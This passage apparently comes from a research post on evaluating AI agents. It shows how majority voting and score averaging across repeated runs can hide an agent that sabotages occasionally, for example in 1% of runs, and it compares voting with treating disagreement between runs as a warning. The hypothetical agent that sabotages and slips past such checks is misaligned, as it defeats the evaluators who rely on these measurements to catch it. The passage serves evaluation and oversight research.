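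| Runs with sabotage | Error-incoherence | Runs needed to see it | Majority of 5 runs sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2 | 99.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 5 | 50% |
| 10% | 90% | 29 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 99% | 299 | 0.001% |

A fault that occurs in most runs shows up within a few, and taking a majority vote across runs exaggerates it, making a 90% failure rate look like 99%. Occasional faults take many runs to find, and voting almost removes them from the results.

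One of the decompositions in the *Hot Mess* paper has a similar limitation. It scores each answer as right or wrong and defines bias by the model's most common answer, so the bias on each question is always 0 or 1. This rounds failure rates much as greedy decoding does, so an agent that sabotages 49% of runs would have a bias of 0.

Averaging scores across runs can make an agent's error look much smaller without changing how often it misbehaves. If an agent sabotages 1% of runs, the expected squared error of a single run is 0.01. If an evaluator averages the scores of 100 runs before calculating the error, it falls fiftyfold, to about 0.0002. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that averaging is also impractical for many real actions, because they can't be undone and tried again.

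Thirty runs per question were enough for stable averages over many questions, but more runs on an individual question kept producing rare answers.

Voting is also less useful for agents than for single questions. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, four models each answered 200 research questions ten times, searching for and reading documents as they went. A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 2 percentage points, because an early mistake often led an agent to take the same wrong steps in every run. About 61% of Claude's errors occurred on questions where it took at most two different sequences of actions in ten runs, compared with 25% of Llama's.

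Using disagreement as a warning worked better. In the study, accepting only answers on which all three runs agreed raised three models' accuracy from 74–82% to 87–88%, but only 54–62% of questions then had an accepted answer. This method would rarely catch the agent that sabotages 1% of runs, because three runs would disagree only about 3% of the time.

Consistent failure doesn't prove a wrong goal either. The model may be unable to do the task, which is how *Capable but Unreliable* interprets agents that fail every time. The grading may also be wrong. On the hardest research questions, the grading program marked 52 sets of consistent answers as wrong, but about 30% of these were correct but written slightly differently, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul". More runs would have repeated the error, but reading one of the answers would have revealed it.
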